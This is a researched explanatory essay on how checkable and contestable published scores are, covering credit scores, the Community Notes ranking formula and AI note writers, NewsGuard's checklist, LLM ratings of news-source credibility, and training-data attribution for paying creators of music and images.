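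In 2026, confidence was still a poor guide to what people knew about credit scores. WTOP's *Survey* (2026) reports that U.S. News questioned 1,200 consumers, and 51% called themselves very knowledgeable about personal finance. Almost 60% of that group wrongly thought that carrying a balance on a card raises a credit score. The article's headline figure, that 59% of people didn't know lenders look at the FICO score, is a less useful measure of ignorance because lenders also use other scores, including those of VantageScore, a co-sponsor of the Federation's surveys.

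People do pick up some practical advice. In 2019, 87% knew that paying loans on time helps. The Consumer Federation of America suggests that knowledge fell partly because household finances had recovered since 2012, so people had less reason to worry about their scores. In another of its surveys, *Survey Shows An Increasing Number of Consumers Have Obtained Their Credit Scores* (2018), people who had recently obtained their scores knew much more than those who hadn't. Seeing a score may teach people something, or people who are already interested may be more likely to look.

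However, the people who most need to understand their scores don't always know the most about them. In 2020, 20% of households with incomes below $25,000 planned to apply for credit within a year, compared with 13% of those above $75,000. Yet the poorer group answered fewer questions correctly, and only 32% had seen any of their scores in the past year, compared with 59% of the richer group. An institution that only posts its formula online might mostly reach people who are already well informed.

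These surveys can't show whether people would have understood a simple formula better, because the companies behind the main American credit scores keep their exact calculations secret. The surveys do show that people learn little about how a score works just from being familiar with it.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated how important it was for each of 20 AI systems to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photos. In later studies, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the system was rationing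 something scarce, such as vaccines.

The researchers then had people choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other end for the reverse. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, people leaned towards accuracy on average, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. The average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so opinions must have varied widely.

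People can want both explanations and accuracy, so rating explanations as important and then choosing accuracy isn't a contradiction. But the slider forced a harsher choice than institutions usually face. Its explainable end was "not at all accurate", whereas a good additive model is often nearly as accurate as the best opaque one. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

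Two British citizens' juries had much longer to think. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, brought together 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry for five days each. The jurors heard from experts, discussed four uses of AI and voted for one of three systems in each case:

| Decision | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
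|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Much of the difference comes from what people could do with an explanation. A stroke patient needs fast treatment, and jurors heard that most patients don't ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors hoped an offender could use one in rehabilitation.

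Jurors also thought accuracy meant different things in different cases. A patient either has had a stroke or hasn't, but jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, some thought the data too subjective for accuracy to mean much, and they wanted to be able to see and challenge any bias in it. Patients are also used to relying on doctors whose reasoning they can't fully follow, and they would still have a doctor to talk to.

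The kidney vote may have depended on whom the jurors had in mind. One juror compared getting a match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you've won. A patient whom the system kept passing over might want to know more. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but for the job scenario they heard from recruitment staff, not rejected applicants. The exact split is also uncertain because there were only 36 jurors. On job applicants, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one.

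The juries are better evidence on criminal justice than the studies by Nussberger and colleagues. People rated explanations most important for parole, but Nussberger and colleagues left parole out of the studies that made people choose between accuracy and explanations. Their finding that people favour accuracy more when the stakes are high came from questions about vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, so it may not apply to a risk score like COMPAS.

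### Understanding, trust and the ability to contest

Making a score easier to understand doesn't necessarily make people trust it more. In the first apartment experiment, people shown the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with eight hidden weights, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment. On the other hand, Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI when they found it opaque, even though they knew it was better at the task than humans. More trust also isn't always good for the person being scored, since the apartment buyers who stuck most closely to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment would have overpaid the most.

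None of these researchers tested whether people could get a wrong score corrected. The jurors expected explanations to help people challenge unfair decisions, but that was an opinion. The closest evidence comes from the three-bathroom apartment, which suggests that institutions should ask people to check their own record before showing them the formula, and should point out any unusual combination of facts. This would help someone like Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS record contained a wrong answer, but not someone whose record is correct and who objects to how the formula weights it.

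A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group a points table and another group SHAP values, and plant a wrong input in some cases and an unreasonable weight in others. They could then count how many people in each group found the problem and could say what the score should have been. Companies in Europe have a reason to want the answer, because the ruling in the Austrian phone case requires explanations that let customers challenge a decision.

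## How do published formulas work for rating posts and news sources?

X uses a published formula to decide which fact-checks to show under posts, and researchers outside the company have reproduced nearly all of its decisions. But nobody can calculate a fact-check's score from its own ratings alone, because the score also depends on how the same people rated other fact-checks. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, uses a checklist whose score anyone can add up by hand. Its critics mostly dispute the answers its staff give.

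### How Community Notes scores a note

In X's Community Notes system, volunteers called contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't go by the majority. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a group from Stanford and X, set out the formula, which predicts the rating that contributor u gives note n:

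predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The constant μ represents the average rating. The rater term iᵤ is higher for contributors who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product is positive when the two match. The note term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note beyond what the raters' generosity and viewpoints would explain. X shows the note if iₙ is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

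The viewpoints could be vectors of any length, but X uses a single number for each, which places every contributor on one line. X's documentation, cited in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), says that this is "to avoid overfitting" and that X expects to use longer vectors as the data grow. The algorithm finds the positions that best explain who agreed with whom, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the resulting line as ideological in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026).

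The computer chooses all these numbers together. According to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, it looks for the values with the smallest total, over all ratings r, of

(r − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the others penalise large numbers. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so if viewpoint can explain a note's support, the computer will mostly use viewpoint rather than the note term.

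For a small example, suppose μ is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and raters are at −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right). With these numbers fixed, only iₙ and fₙ remain to be found for each note:

| Who rated the note | Rated it helpful | Note term iₙ | Note viewpoint fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people on the left | 100 | 0.33 | −0.83 | No |
| 80 on the left, 20 on the right | All 80 on the left, nobody on the right | 0.28 | −0.91 | No |
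| 50 on the left, 50 on the right | 35 on each side | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |

For the first note, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.33 + (−0.5 × −0.83), or about 0.95, close to the 1 that everyone gave. But 0.42 of this comes from the viewpoint product, more than from the note term. The third note has the smallest share of helpful ratings, yet it is the only one X would show. Both sides rated it alike, so viewpoint can't explain any of its support.

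With the raters fixed, the calculation is much like drawing a straight line through a graph of the ratings, with the raters' positions along the bottom. The note term depends on the line's height at the centre, position 0, so a low rating can raise it. Suppose ten people at +0.2 all rate a note helpful, which gives it a note term of 0.59. If an eleventh person, further right at +0.5, then rates it not helpful, the note term rises to 0.63, because the low rating tilts the line down at the far right and up at the centre.

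Selvam and colleagues proved that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score in this way, though they describe such cases as rare. A Community Notes contributor therefore can't always be sure which way a rating will move the score, whereas in a points table the sign of each weight shows which way an answer moves the total.

### Who can check a score?

X says that it publishes the algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit them. X's *Open-source code description* explains how to download the ratings, put them in the same folder as the code and run it with one command. For *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the code, and 99.7% of the note statuses matched X's. This is strong evidence that X uses the code it publishes. Outsiders cannot check COMPAS or American credit scores in this way.

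However, the download Selvam and colleagues used contained 1.8 million notes and nearly 150 million ratings, and they ran their experiments on a machine with 40 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. A university can manage this, but most of the people whose posts receive notes can't. X also releases the ratings 48 hours late, so nobody outside the company can check a note's score while a new post is spreading fastest.

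The formula is also only part of the system. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the official documentation, describes several versions of the model that use different subsets of the ratings, such as those from countries where the programme is well established or on a particular topic. X then reconciles their results. It sets a higher threshold for a note if an unexpected number of raters call it incorrect.

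In February 2025 X added a much simpler rule for rejecting notes. A note becomes "Not Helpful" if at least three people on each side of the line have rated it, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3. For example, averages of 0.4 on the left and 0.2 on the right have a mean of 0.3, so X rejects the note. Anyone could apply this rule by hand, but they would still need the full calculation to find out which side each rater is on.

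A note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. People can understand this principle, and argue that it's a bad way to choose fact-checks, without running the code. But if X rejects a contributor's note, the contributor can't work out for themselves how many more ratings it needed, or from whom.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, cites an outside study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The paper also cites a 46% drop in reposts once a post has a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a literature review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), reports that users prefer notes to plain misinformation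 labels, probably because notes explain what is wrong.

Most notes never appear, though. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3% of notes in the programme's first four years reached Helpful status, after an average of 26 hours. Nearly 88% never got a verdict. The post with the most notes was Donald Trump's mugshot, which he shared with the words "Election Interference". None of its 90 notes reached Helpful status.

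A note can fail to appear because too few people rate it, or because the formula requires that people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Such agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when the facts themselves divide people by party. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 1.9 million notes, along with data on political positions in 13 countries, and concluded that the system moderates polarizing content too little "by design". Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor and the Associated Press disputed this, and people and bots wrote notes, but none appeared.

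A note rated Helpful may not keep that status. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, in data up to mid-2024. Once a note became visible, contributors whose views differed from its writer's gave it more negative ratings. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by left-leaning authors. Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated groups can also fake agreement between the two sides, and X has changed the algorithm to make this harder.

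Critics have also complained that notes appear too slowly. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. But the largest change was to let AI write notes.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, anyone who passes X's quality checks has been able to run an AI that proposes notes. People still rate the notes, and the same formula selects which ones to show. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI wrote 7.4% of all notes in the first seven months, and that 18.0% of its notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of notes by people.

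X then became the main writer of Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues report that X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of them in June 2026. DiResta's article *Briefing* (2026), in the newsletter Indicator, reports that the program's six accounts wrote 55% in September. About 9% of the accounts' notes reached Helpful status, counting the ones X deleted, a rate no better than that of other leading bots. DiResta points out that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and X has now taken back much of that power.

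The formula still makes the final decision, but the Community Writer filters out many posts and drafts first. Its largest stream held 682,889 posts over four weeks, and a small neural network dropped 83% of them. Versions of X's Grok model drafted notes on 76,787 of the rest, and other models rejected most of the drafts. X submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 of those posts received a Helpful note from the program. Human contributors can still write about any post that the program skips, but 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no note by a person.

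X has also published the Community Writer's code and its instructions to Grok. As with X's recommendation code, reading them doesn't show why the model picked one post over another. So outsiders can check how every note is scored, but they can't check the program's choice of posts in the same way.

### NewsGuard's checklist

NewsGuard, an American company, has journalists check news sites against nine criteria. Under its published weights, a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none:

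| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
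| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site that fails the first three criteria and passes the rest scores 100 − 22 − 18 − 12.5 = 47.5. Its editor can see that an effective corrections policy would raise the score to 60. NewsGuard's ratings of other sites don't affect the score, whereas a Community Notes score can change when people rate other notes.

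The difficult part is deciding whether a site passes. Anyone can see whether it names its writers, but people can disagree about how many false stories count as "repeatedly", or whether a story was false. For example, NewsGuard accused Consortium News, an American site, of publishing false claims about Ukraine, including that the United States backed a coup there in 2014. The site stood by its reporting and sued in 2023. The two sides disagreed about history, and making the first criterion worth 10 points instead of 22 would not have resolved that.

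The invented news-source score has the same problem, because its share of accurate claims depends on fact-checkers' verdicts. NewsGuard's all-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse, because a site that barely fails the first criterion loses as many points as one that makes up stories every day.

Conservative politicians and publishers accuse NewsGuard of bias against right-leaning sites, while the company says it applies the same criteria to everyone. The dispute has reached the American government because advertisers use the ratings to decide where to place ads. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission investigated NewsGuard and also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that restrict their use of such ratings. Publishing the weights did not protect NewsGuard from the accusation, since a biased analyst could still score sites unfairly using reasonable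 weights. To test for bias, outsiders would need to judge a sample of sites from both sides without knowing NewsGuard's answers, then compare the results criterion by criterion.

### Asking a language model to rate the source

A language model can rate a news site within seconds, without a checklist. Yang and Menczer (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. They compared ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the sites in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and human experts.

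An institution therefore can't check a model's ratings just by asking a second model. Two models may agree because they learned from similar text, including the same mistakes. The larger models in the test more often declined to rate a site because they lacked information, while the smaller ones made more errors.

All nine models also favoured left-leaning American sources in their default settings. When the researchers told them to take on a partisan identity, their ratings shifted strongly towards that side. A short instruction that readers never see could therefore change a site's score. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may agree better with experts. But even with a better model, the site's editor would have no weight to dispute or criterion to meet. The editor could ask for a written explanation, but it may not give the real reason for the score.

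People who disagree with a NewsGuard rating can at least see which criterion they dispute. If a site fails on corrections, its editor can point to the corrections it has published. An editor whose site gets 0.4 out of 1 for credibility from a language model doesn't know whether corrections affected the score.

### Forethought's track records for public figures

A language model may be easier to check if it judges one claim at a time. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a browser tool that rates public figures on the reliability of their past statements. It would work roughly as follows:

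1. Collect a person's public statements.
2. Pick out a sample of dated claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model judge each one: whether primary sources support the claim, whether the prediction came true, or whether the person kept the promise in reasonable time.
4. Combine the results into a separate rating for each type of claim, and let users look into the method.

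For instance, a politician might have got 170 of 200 factual claims and 22 of 40 predictions right, and kept 4 of 10 promises. If the tool took percentages, the ratings would be 85%, 55% and 40%. A reader could easily check these sums and see that the politician's factual claims are more reliable than their predictions, which a single reputation score would hide.

The reader could also open a claim and compare the verdict with the primary source. They couldn't follow how the model reached it, but they often wouldn't need to. To dispute a verdict on "unemployment fell last year", for example, they would only need the unemployment figures. A verdict on one claim is therefore easier to challenge than a verdict on a whole news site.

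Vague claims are harder to score, so Forethought suggests taking a weighted average over their plausible meanings. Suppose a mayor says that crime is "out of control". The model might give a weight of 0.6 to "crime rose this year", which is true, and 0.4 to "crime is at a record high", which is false. The claim would score 0.6. The sum is simple, but the weights come from the language model, and a critic could reasonably choose different ones. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests that users could choose which sources to trust. Two readers might then see different scores for the same politician, so the public would no longer have a shared score to debate.

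Errors in individual verdicts can also add up to a biased rating. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT was about 90% accurate at identifying false headlines, and warn that people can come to doubt accurate information when a model labels true claims as false. A model can be 90% accurate overall and still be politically biased. Suppose two politicians are each accurate 85% of the time, and a model labels 10% of each politician's false claims as true. If it also labels 5% of the first politician's true claims and 15% of the second's as false, their ratings will be about 82% and 74%. The model's errors would cause the entire 8-point gap, even though the published arithmetic was correct.

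Auditors could find such a gap by having people from different parties check a random sample of verdicts for each politician. Forethought says an auditable method is probably essential for trust, partly because unreliable people would have a reason to attack the tool. It suggests that individual assessments may need to be auditable too. They probably do, because no one could detect the bias in this example from the method and the totals alone.

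Forethought thinks the tool is more or less feasible with current technology and would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. It expects more trouble getting people to use the tool and avoiding lawsuits. It also worries that people might avoid saying anything interesting, or delete old statements that turned out to be wrong, so it proposes tracking both.

People could read the tool's list of sampled claims, the verdict and source for each, and the arithmetic that combines them, but not how the language model chose the claims, interpreted vague ones or reasoned. A politician could dispute any listed verdict, but to argue that the tool had sampled the wrong claims, they would also need the full collection of statements and the rule for choosing among them.

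## Do simple attribution scores measure real influence?

Simple attribution scores are good at finding works that resemble an AI model's output, but they often miss the works that influenced it. More complex methods identify influential works better in some tests but fail badly in others. Once a model has learned from enough works, removing any one of them may barely change its output, which leaves little individual influence to measure.

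Generative models, which produce new text, images or music, learn from works that people made. A company that wants to share its income with those people needs an attribution score for each work. It can measure how similar the work is to the model's output, or estimate how the output would have changed if the work had been missing from the training data. Researchers call this field training-data attribution.

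### Two nearly identical songs

Suppose a company trains a music model on three songs, and a new song from the model earns $10 for the three songwriters. Songs A and B are near-duplicates, and the new song sounds like both. Song C sounds quite different, but the model learned a chord sequence from it. Training on A or B alone improves the model's ability to produce the new song by 0.29 on some scale. Training on both improves it by only 0.30, because the two songs are so similar. Song C adds 0.10, whether or not the model also trains on A or B.

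The company could pay in proportion to similarity, to the effect of removing each song, or to the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP:

| Song | Similarity | Pays | Effect of removal | Pays | Shapley value | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | $4.75 | 0.01 | $0.83 | 0.15 | $3.75 |
| B | 0.95 | $4.75 | 0.01 | $0.83 | 0.15 | $3.75 |
| C | 0.10 | $0.50 | 0.10 | $8.33 | 0.10 | $2.50 |

Song A's Shapley value is 0.15, the average of the 0.29 it adds if it comes before B and the 0.01 it adds if it comes after.

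The removal score correctly measures the effect of leaving out one song, but it is a strange way to divide money. The writers of A and B get $1.67 between them, although removing both songs would do three times as much damage as removing C. The Shapley values add up to 0.40, the three songs' combined contribution, so they are the most faithful basis for sharing the $10. Similarity gives A and B too much and C almost nothing.

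Song A's writer can roughly check the similarity score by listening to the two songs. Checking the removal score requires training the model again without song A. An exact Shapley value would require training a separate model on every combination of songs.

Even the similarity score is only partly checkable. A listener can hear a resemblance, but the 0.95 usually comes from comparing vectors that a neural network produced. *ARIA* (2026), a paper on music attribution, points out that such a score depends on which aspects of music the network captures. A single number doesn't show, for example, that two songs share only a melody.

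### Estimating removal without retraining

Retraining a large model once for every song would take too much computation, so most of the complex methods use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a song. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how that weight would have to change to make the model better at producing a particular work. If the gradients of a training song and a generated song point in similar directions, training on the first probably helped the model produce the second.

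The simplest score is the product of the two gradients, treated as vectors. Influence functions, a more careful version, use

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ g(work)

where g is a gradient, and H describes how firmly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place. The final step is a product of two vectors, just as in many similarity scores. But the vectors can have billions of entries, and no songwriter could say what any of them stands for.

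### Tests on language models

Similarity methods did surprisingly well in an early comparison. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used two tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. For each of 50 predictions, they deleted the 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far its confidence in the original answer fell. On the first task, confidence fell by 0.54 for both the best similarity method and the best gradient method, compared with 0.02 for random deletions. On the second, it fell by 0.45 for the gradient method and 0.31 for the similarity method.

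Similarity was also much faster to compute, taking less than 0.0001 seconds per prediction, while influence functions covering five layers of the network took about five minutes. The two kinds of method ranked the training examples quite differently overall, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence.

The successful similarity scores compared vectors from inside the model, which outsiders usually can't get. In another test, the researchers looked for the training examples behind the model's error of treating shared words as proof that one sentence followed from another. Searching with the model's own vectors found examples with noticeably more shared words than average, but vectors from a separate, general-purpose language network did no better than random selection. A songwriter with only the finished recordings would be limited to the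 weaker kind of similarity, computed from outside the model.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the best method depends on what people want the score to measure. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages and looked for the passages behind its answers to 5,415 factual questions. They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with BM25, a decades-old search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight.

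BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. A method scored 1 if the first passage it returned stated the fact, ½ if the second was the first to do so, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. But training the model for one more step on each of the top ten passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

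Some of the influential passages would be strange to pay for because they don't state the fact in question. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, it was an irrelevant page about a podcast, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise. A newspaper that wants payment for reporting a fact would prefer BM25, which matches words, and its editor could check the result by reading the article. But if publishers are paid for shaping the model, word matching often rewards the wrong one. Chang and colleagues' test also measures the effect of showing the model a passage again, which may differ from the effect of never having shown it.

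Gradient methods have particular trouble when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught language models invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. BM25, a word-matching method, remained strong, partly because the invented names were easy to match.

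Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. Only a few words in each document state the fact, but the standard methods average their scores with those of all the other words. Changing how the gradient is calculated and keeping only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, the benchmark counts all 50 documents as correct. Like songs A and B, each one supports the answer, but a model might learn the fact almost as well from the other 49.

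### Tests on music

Similarity scores barely predicted real influence in the most direct test on songs. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 28,000 pieces of pop melody and harmony and had it generate 500 new ones. They then retrained it without various random subsets of the training pieces and checked how well each method predicted which subsets mattered most. Two gradient methods reached rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.41 with the real effects, while three similarity measures reached only 0.01 to 0.07.

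Bad software doesn't seem to explain this, because listeners' ratings of pairs of pieces followed the computer's similarity scores. Similarity did identify the few most influential pieces. But some pieces that sounded similar had made the model less likely to produce the new song, and others that sounded different had made it much more likely to. Deng and colleagues call the different-sounding ones "hidden influencers", and song C in the invented example is one. A royalty system that used similarity would pay the owners of hidden influencers almost nothing.

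A correlation of 0.41 shows that gradient scores contain real information about influence, but it is still low for a system that pays individuals, because many songs would be far from their correct place in the ranking.

The rule that turns scores into money also matters. It can be simple however the scores are produced, so songwriters could debate it without understanding gradients. Deng and colleagues simulated several rules. When the ten top-ranked pieces for each new song shared its royalties equally, the best-paid 1% of pieces received 13% of all the money. When payments fell with rank, so that the second piece got half as much as the first and the third got a third as much, the best-paid 1% received 23%.

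Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI tried another approach on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, using a model trained on 115,000 tracks. They adjusted the model to "unlearn" a generated track and measured which training tracks it then handled worse. This avoids retraining, but the method took about 20 minutes on one high-end processor and another five hours on eight for each generated track.

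To choose the settings, Choi and colleagues made the model unlearn a track from the training data and checked whether that track came out as the most affected. With the best settings, it did. With another setting, the unlearned track's average rank was about 6,600, because the software had padded short tracks with silence and the model mostly unlearned the silence. For new music, the method's scores correlated with those of four other methods at between 0.11 and 0.56. Choi and colleagues did not retrain the model without the top-ranked tracks, so their experiment doesn't show which method was closest to the truth.

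Colleagues at Sony AI later ran such a check on images in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami et al., 2026). They deleted the images that each method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and used AUC to measure how reliably this changed a generated picture more than random deletions did. The unlearning method that the music study had adapted scored between 0.51 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Similarity between vectors from CLIP, a network that represents images and text, scored between 0.65 and 0.72. The team's improved unlearning method scored between 0.76 and 0.90. These results show that a method designed to measure causes can do worse than one that only compares appearances, though music may differ from pictures.

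Even a good estimate may combine different kinds of influence. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, split each music attribution score into three parts:

score = global + group + specific

The global part is a track's average score over all the generated songs. The group part is the track's average score within a cluster of songs with similar scores, minus the global part. The specific part is the track's score for one song minus its group average. If a track scores 5 for one song, averages 4 within that song's group and averages 3 overall, its global part is 3, its group part is 1 and its specific part is 1.

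Han and colleagues found that the global and group parts were too large to ignore in all four models and with every attribution method they tried. A company that paid by the raw scores would keep paying the owners of the same few tracks for almost any new song. That could be reasonable for subscription income if those tracks improve the model in general, but it would be misleading to tell the owners that each payment was for influencing a particular song. Han and colleagues also note that earlier research linked global influence to outliers and to training examples that the model predicts badly, so high payments might also go to unusual recordings instead of useful ones.

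### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford, two researchers at MIT, reported in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (August 2026) that influence on a particular output can be too spread out to assign to anyone. They studied image generators that turn random noise into pictures, and built each one from many smaller models trained on different parts of the data. To remove an artist, they switched off every smaller model that had trained on that artist's work. This left a generator none of whose parts had trained on the artist's work, without any retraining.

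They removed each image, person or artist in turn and generated the same picture again from the same random noise. The largest change they could cause this way is the picture's counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest distance between y and yᵢ

where y is the original picture and yᵢ is the version without item i. If the radius is close to zero, no single item made a noticeable difference.

Across 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the radius shrank as the training data grew. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. They also found it when they removed everything by one artist or every photograph of one person. In one case, the closest match to a generated picture among 50,000 artworks was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. A similarity score would have credited Jones, but removing all his paintings left the picture largely unchanged. Such false attributions became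 more common as the training sets grew.

The unusual design could have produced the effect, since averaging many small models might dilute each item's influence. To check, the researchers trained 1,282 ordinary models and found the same decline, though only between 256 and 1,024 images of handwritten digits. They also divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which kept the share of missing data constant, and the influence still declined. But the groups were random, so the remaining data always contained similar digits. A record label with a distinctive catalogue might be harder to replace.

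Dai and Gifford suspect that the cause is redundancy, as with songs A and B. If 100,000 interchangeable songs together contribute 0.30, removing one changes almost nothing, and each has a Shapley value of 0.000003. No current method could reliably detect differences that small. An equal split would be about as faithful as any complex method, and every songwriter could check it.

That wouldn't hold for every output. Even models that learned from about a billion images produce a near-copy of a training image roughly once in a million tries, and similarity would often identify the source. Attribution decay also doesn't rule out measuring the influence of large groups of works, and *Guda* (2026) proposes a method for estimating it. A company could use a complex method to divide money between, say, jazz and folk, and then split each share equally among the songs. Dai and Gifford's result also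 helps explain why some attribution methods pass their tests. Serrà and colleagues removed up to 40% of the training data at once, which can show that a method finds influential sets of images, but not that any one image mattered.

It is still unknown whether the decay affects large language models, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). In the same article, law professor James Grimmelmann says that the work gives reason to think attribution "will fail for interesting models", and that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

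### What music companies use and disclose

STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, already combines a simple rule with a complex one. It divides the fees that AI companies pay for training equally among all the works in its licence. For revenue from the music that a model generates, STIM plans to use attribution, which it calls "relatively new and untested". Where attribution proves unreliable, STIM will divide the money according to how the AI service used the works in its training data. For now, AI companies must submit monthly analyses from an attribution provider such as Sureel so that STIM can evaluate the technology.

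A songwriter can check the equal split by dividing the total by the number of works, but can check much less about Sureel's percentages because the technology is proprietary. According to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, Sureel's patent describes "static attribution vectors" that the system learns while the model trains. On a web page, Sureel describes the scores both as "carefully tuned to best match human perception" and as founded on the mathematics of how each work came about. Deng and colleagues found that perception and causal influence differ for most songs, so a score that closely matched one would usually be a poor measure of the other.

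Sureel's ownership also raises doubts. Warner Music bought the company in June 2026, and ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that Sureel will continue as an independent platform. In *What does an attribution engine actually do?*, the music publisher Monica Corton argues that whoever runs such a system should have no connection to any AI platform or rights holder. Songwriters signed to Warner's rivals would have good reason to agree, since they can't inspect the calculation.

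Independent tests of attribution scores would be more helpful than promises that they work. Interspace Music's *IMPEL and Sureel AI Launch AI Attribution Sandbox* describes a trial, announced in July 2026 by Sureel and the publishers' group IMPEL, that lets independent publishers examine whether the technology allocates value fairly. The trial would be most useful if it compared Sureel's percentages with the effect of retraining a model without a publisher's catalogue.

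Other companies avoid measuring influence on each song. Musicologize, a website about music copyright, reports that ElevenLabs and LANDR share revenue with the artists whose catalogues train their models, and that Udio has a feature that credits the artist a user is covering. Software can also log which recordings a user feeds in to make a new track. That log is easy to read, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that it doesn't fully account for what the model learned in training.

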